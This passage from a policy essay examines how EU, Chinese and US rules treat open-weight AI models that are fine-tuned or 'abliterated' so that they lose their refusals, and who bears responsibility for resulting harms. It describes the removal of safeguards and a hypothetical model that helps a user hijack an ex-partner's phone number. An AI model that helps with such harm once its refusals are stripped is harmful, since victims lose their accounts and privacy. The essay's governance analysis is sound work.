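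6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the line. If Cursor added three times as much, Composer 2's total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵, well above it. Providers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the model against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. The estimate is rough, but if it is right, Cursor would have to do the kind of safety testing that is missing from its technical report. It would not have to publish the results.

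The compute threshold is a poor guide to whether a model has lost its refusals. Suppose the phone company in the earlier example started from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If the 20,000 support conversations average 500 tokens and the company trains on them three times, it uses about one 500,000th of Meta's compute. The expert who removed nearly all of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500 probably used about one 25,000th of Moonshot's compute. Both amounts are far below a third, so neither the company nor the expert would become a provider under this rule.

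The EU's Product Liability Directive could also apply to companies that adapt a model. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, can be liable as if it were the manufacturer. This rule has no compute threshold. A change usually counts as substantial if it raises the risk and the manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment, so an accidental loss of refusals could qualify.

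But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data. If a thief used the phone company's model to take over someone's number and empty their bank account, the directive probably wouldn't cover the lost money. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and that exemption may protect a hobbyist who uploads an abliterated model.

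### China's tiers

China's government has encouraged open-weight releases while gradually building a system for restricting some of them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, made in May 2026 at a roundtable held by a court within China's Supreme People's Court. Basic, general-purpose models would need only to be registered, while more advanced ones would need a security assessment and face export controls. The most sensitive models would generally not be released openly. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

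Both proposals could restrict a model because of what it can do, regardless of what it refuses. That makes sense for open weights, since refusals are easy to remove. If China had adopted Huang's rule as written, Z.ai could not have published GLM-5.3, which it trained to find software flaws.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) considers why Beijing has allowed open-weight releases so far. Webster doubts the common theory that Beijing will act when dissidents start using open models against the Communist Party, because people in China who want to reach a large audience still have to use platforms that check their identity and monitor what they post. Webster considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Open releases also win Chinese companies users and attention abroad, which gives Beijing a reason to tolerate some risk.

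In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed a first set of rules. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the draft would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. It would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the draft's exemptions reflected a tiered, category-based approach.

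The numerical limits are high. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that compute, by the estimate above, and has about half that many parameters. The draft also covers models of any size trained on data that China classes as important to national security.

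The draft is surprisingly lenient towards open release. A Chinese company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would generally need an export licence, but one that published the weights would get automatic approval. Technology that is already public would be exempt. If the main aim were to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, publication should face the stricter rule, because it spreads them much further than a single sale does. The draft looks more like an attempt to let the Chinese government see what companies plan to release while still allowing most releases.

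Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Yuyuan Tantian says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty and then released models openly. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have come out by early December.

Even in final form, these rules could affect only which models a foreign company can download in future. They would not govern what it does with a model it already has, so Cursor, for example, could keep training Kimi K2.5 however it liked.

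### The American position

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on using or adapting Chinese open-weight models, but it has come close to acting against some of their developers. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. American companies need a licence to export certain goods to foreign organisations on that list. Uren reports that in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies accused of copying American models.

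By mid-October the administration had not listed any of the open-weight developers over those accusations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that includes banning government purchases and supporting American open-weight models.

Cheung and Wang write that the US government also has no legal tool for controlling the weights themselves. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

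The government has much more power over hosted models than over open-weight ones. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) explains that the June order against Anthropic required a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

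American policy on testing also treats open models more lightly. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that in August the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing the most capable models before release. Under the plan, developers are asked to submit closed American models with leading cyberattack abilities, but American open-weight models are exempt unless they make a leap in ability. An open release is permanent, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The exemption might still be reasonable while American open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

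The proposal most relevant to adapted models would make American companies say publicly when they use Chinese models. Officials have discussed it as a way to discourage reliance on these models without a ban, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. A House Homeland Security Committee report from the same month (2026) finds that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee compares the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which the government later paid to remove.

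A disclosure rule would probably have made Cursor name Kimi K2.5 at launch. It would be more useful for safety if it covered starting models from every country and required companies to name the exact version. A customer told only that a product is "based on Chinese AI" can't compare its refusals with those of the original model. A rule limited to Chinese models also wouldn't require a company that weakened Llama's refusals to disclose anything.

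### Who is responsible for a harm

Suppose the phone company releases its first tuned version without testing it, and the model explains to a customer how to move an ex-partner's number to another SIM card. The customer does it and reads the ex-partner's messages. One argument holds that four parties share responsibility:

1. The original developer could foresee that further training might weaken the model's refusals.
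2. The adapting company caused the refusal to disappear.
3. The host could have blocked the request.
4. The user did the harm.
5. Anyone who could foresee a harm, helped cause it, could have stopped it or did it shares responsibility for it.

The first premise is true of training in general. Researchers showed in 2023 that even harmless data can weaken refusals, and before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried retraining it for harm because it expected others to do the same. Uren is certain that someone will remove the safeguards from each capable new model. But a developer can't foresee what a particular phone company will do with its support chats, so the premise gives the developer a reason to warn and to test but doesn't make the developer responsible for every later mistake.

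The second premise needs evidence in each case, such as a paired test. If the starting model already helps with the same request, as GLM-5.2 did with exploit tasks, the company's training did not remove a refusal, though it may have made the help more effective.

Whether anyone could have blocked the request depends on how people run the model. The phone company hosts its own, so the third premise makes it responsible in two ways. Someone who runs a model on a laptop is the host, and nobody else can block their requests. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model it knows to be dangerous, but it doesn't see people's requests to the model.

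The fourth premise is the least controversial, but it doesn't cover every harm. If a medical model with weakened safeguards recommends a dangerous dose and the nurse using it trusts the answer, the nurse has at most made a mistake.

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. A company that makes kitchen knives can foresee that someone will use one in an attack, yet few people would hold it responsible. Foreseeing a harm seems to create a duty only when a party could also reasonably have done something about it. With that condition added to the premise, the argument's conclusion varies from case to case.

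The phone company's model lost refusals by accident, but the company could have found the problem by running a few hundred prompts through the original and adapted versions, so it bears most of the responsibility after the user. A small firm that had never heard of this risk would have a better excuse if the developer had not warned about it, though that excuse gets weaker as the research becomes better known.

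A company that abliterates a model intends to remove its refusals, even if it does not intend what users then do. It bears more responsibility if it publishes the model for anyone to use than if it controls access, as EdgeRunner could.

New York's highest court has ruled on a similar question about machines. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, since it had no duty to build a safety feature that nobody could get around. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a case about a meat grinder missing its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people of the danger of removing a guard.

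By analogy, a developer would not have to pay for the harm done with every abliterated copy of its model, but might have to warn companies adapting the model that further training can change what it refuses. The comparison is limited because removing the safety gate from one machine endangers the people who work near it, while uploading an abliterated model removes the safeguard for everyone who downloads it.

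A company that hides where its model came from takes on more responsibility. Customers and others can't compare the model with the original, and the original developer can't warn them about known weaknesses. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 left out Moonshot, which developed the starting model, so Cursor could hardly have blamed Moonshot's training if Composer 2 had helped someone break into a server. No such harm has been reported, and Moonshot apparently knew about the arrangement through its partnership with Cursor. In a longer chain of adaptations, the original developer might not know its model was being used.

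### Where the law should put the burden

The argument for holding original developers responsible is that only they can act before the weights are published, and publication can't be reversed. They can leave hazardous data out of training, retrain a model to find out how dangerous it could become, and delay or withhold its release. Many of the people who later remove safeguards are anonymous or have no money, so a victim who can sue only them may get nothing. If developers never pay for such harms, they have less reason to spend money on preventing them.

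Full liability would go too far, however, because no developer could insure against everything that strangers might do with a model, and most would stop releasing weights. A narrower rule could make a developer liable if it publishes a highly capable model without testing what others could turn it into, or if it hides the results. To comply with such a rule, OpenAI would have had to do little more than it did for gpt-oss.

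The adapting company is in a better position to prevent the loss of refusals. It chooses the data and the training method, knows what its customers will ask, and earns money from the result. It can run a paired test before release, which neither the original developer nor the user can do. Unlike an anonymous uploader, it usually has an address and assets, so a court can enforce a ruling against it.

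Companies that adapt a model can't always judge the risks that a legal duty would make them responsible for. A retailer can test whether its support model reveals customers' addresses, but it lacks the expertise to judge whether an answer about viruses is dangerous. If the original model can give dangerous answers, the retailer inherits a risk that it didn't create and can't measure. The original developer should therefore be responsible for the model's dangerous abilities, and should publish test prompts that adapting companies can run without being experts.

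Others would leave open release unrestricted. Open weights let a hospital keep its records on its own machines, let researchers study how safeguards fail, and prevent a few companies from deciding who may use AI. Hugging Face was able to investigate a serious attack because a capable open model was available when hosted ones refused. The Llama case also suggests that restrictions mainly limit people who would have behaved well anyway, and a limit in one country may lead users to switch to models from another.

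Another reason not to worry, an engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang, is that few people could get enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that threatens national security. That may be true of a threat to China as a whole, but a criminal who wants to break into a small company needs far less computing power and can rent it by the hour.

The argument for unrestricted release is convincing for most models, which add little to what people can already download. It is much weaker for a model that is clearly more dangerous than any other open one. Whoever releases that model can't undo the release once evidence of harm appears, and can't justify it by pointing to earlier models. Regulating adapted models mainly by the compute used to adapt them would also be a mistake, because removing a very capable model's refusals can take little compute, and training that uses far more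 may not make a model any more dangerous. A better rule would depend on what the finished model can do and whether its maker has tested what it refuses.
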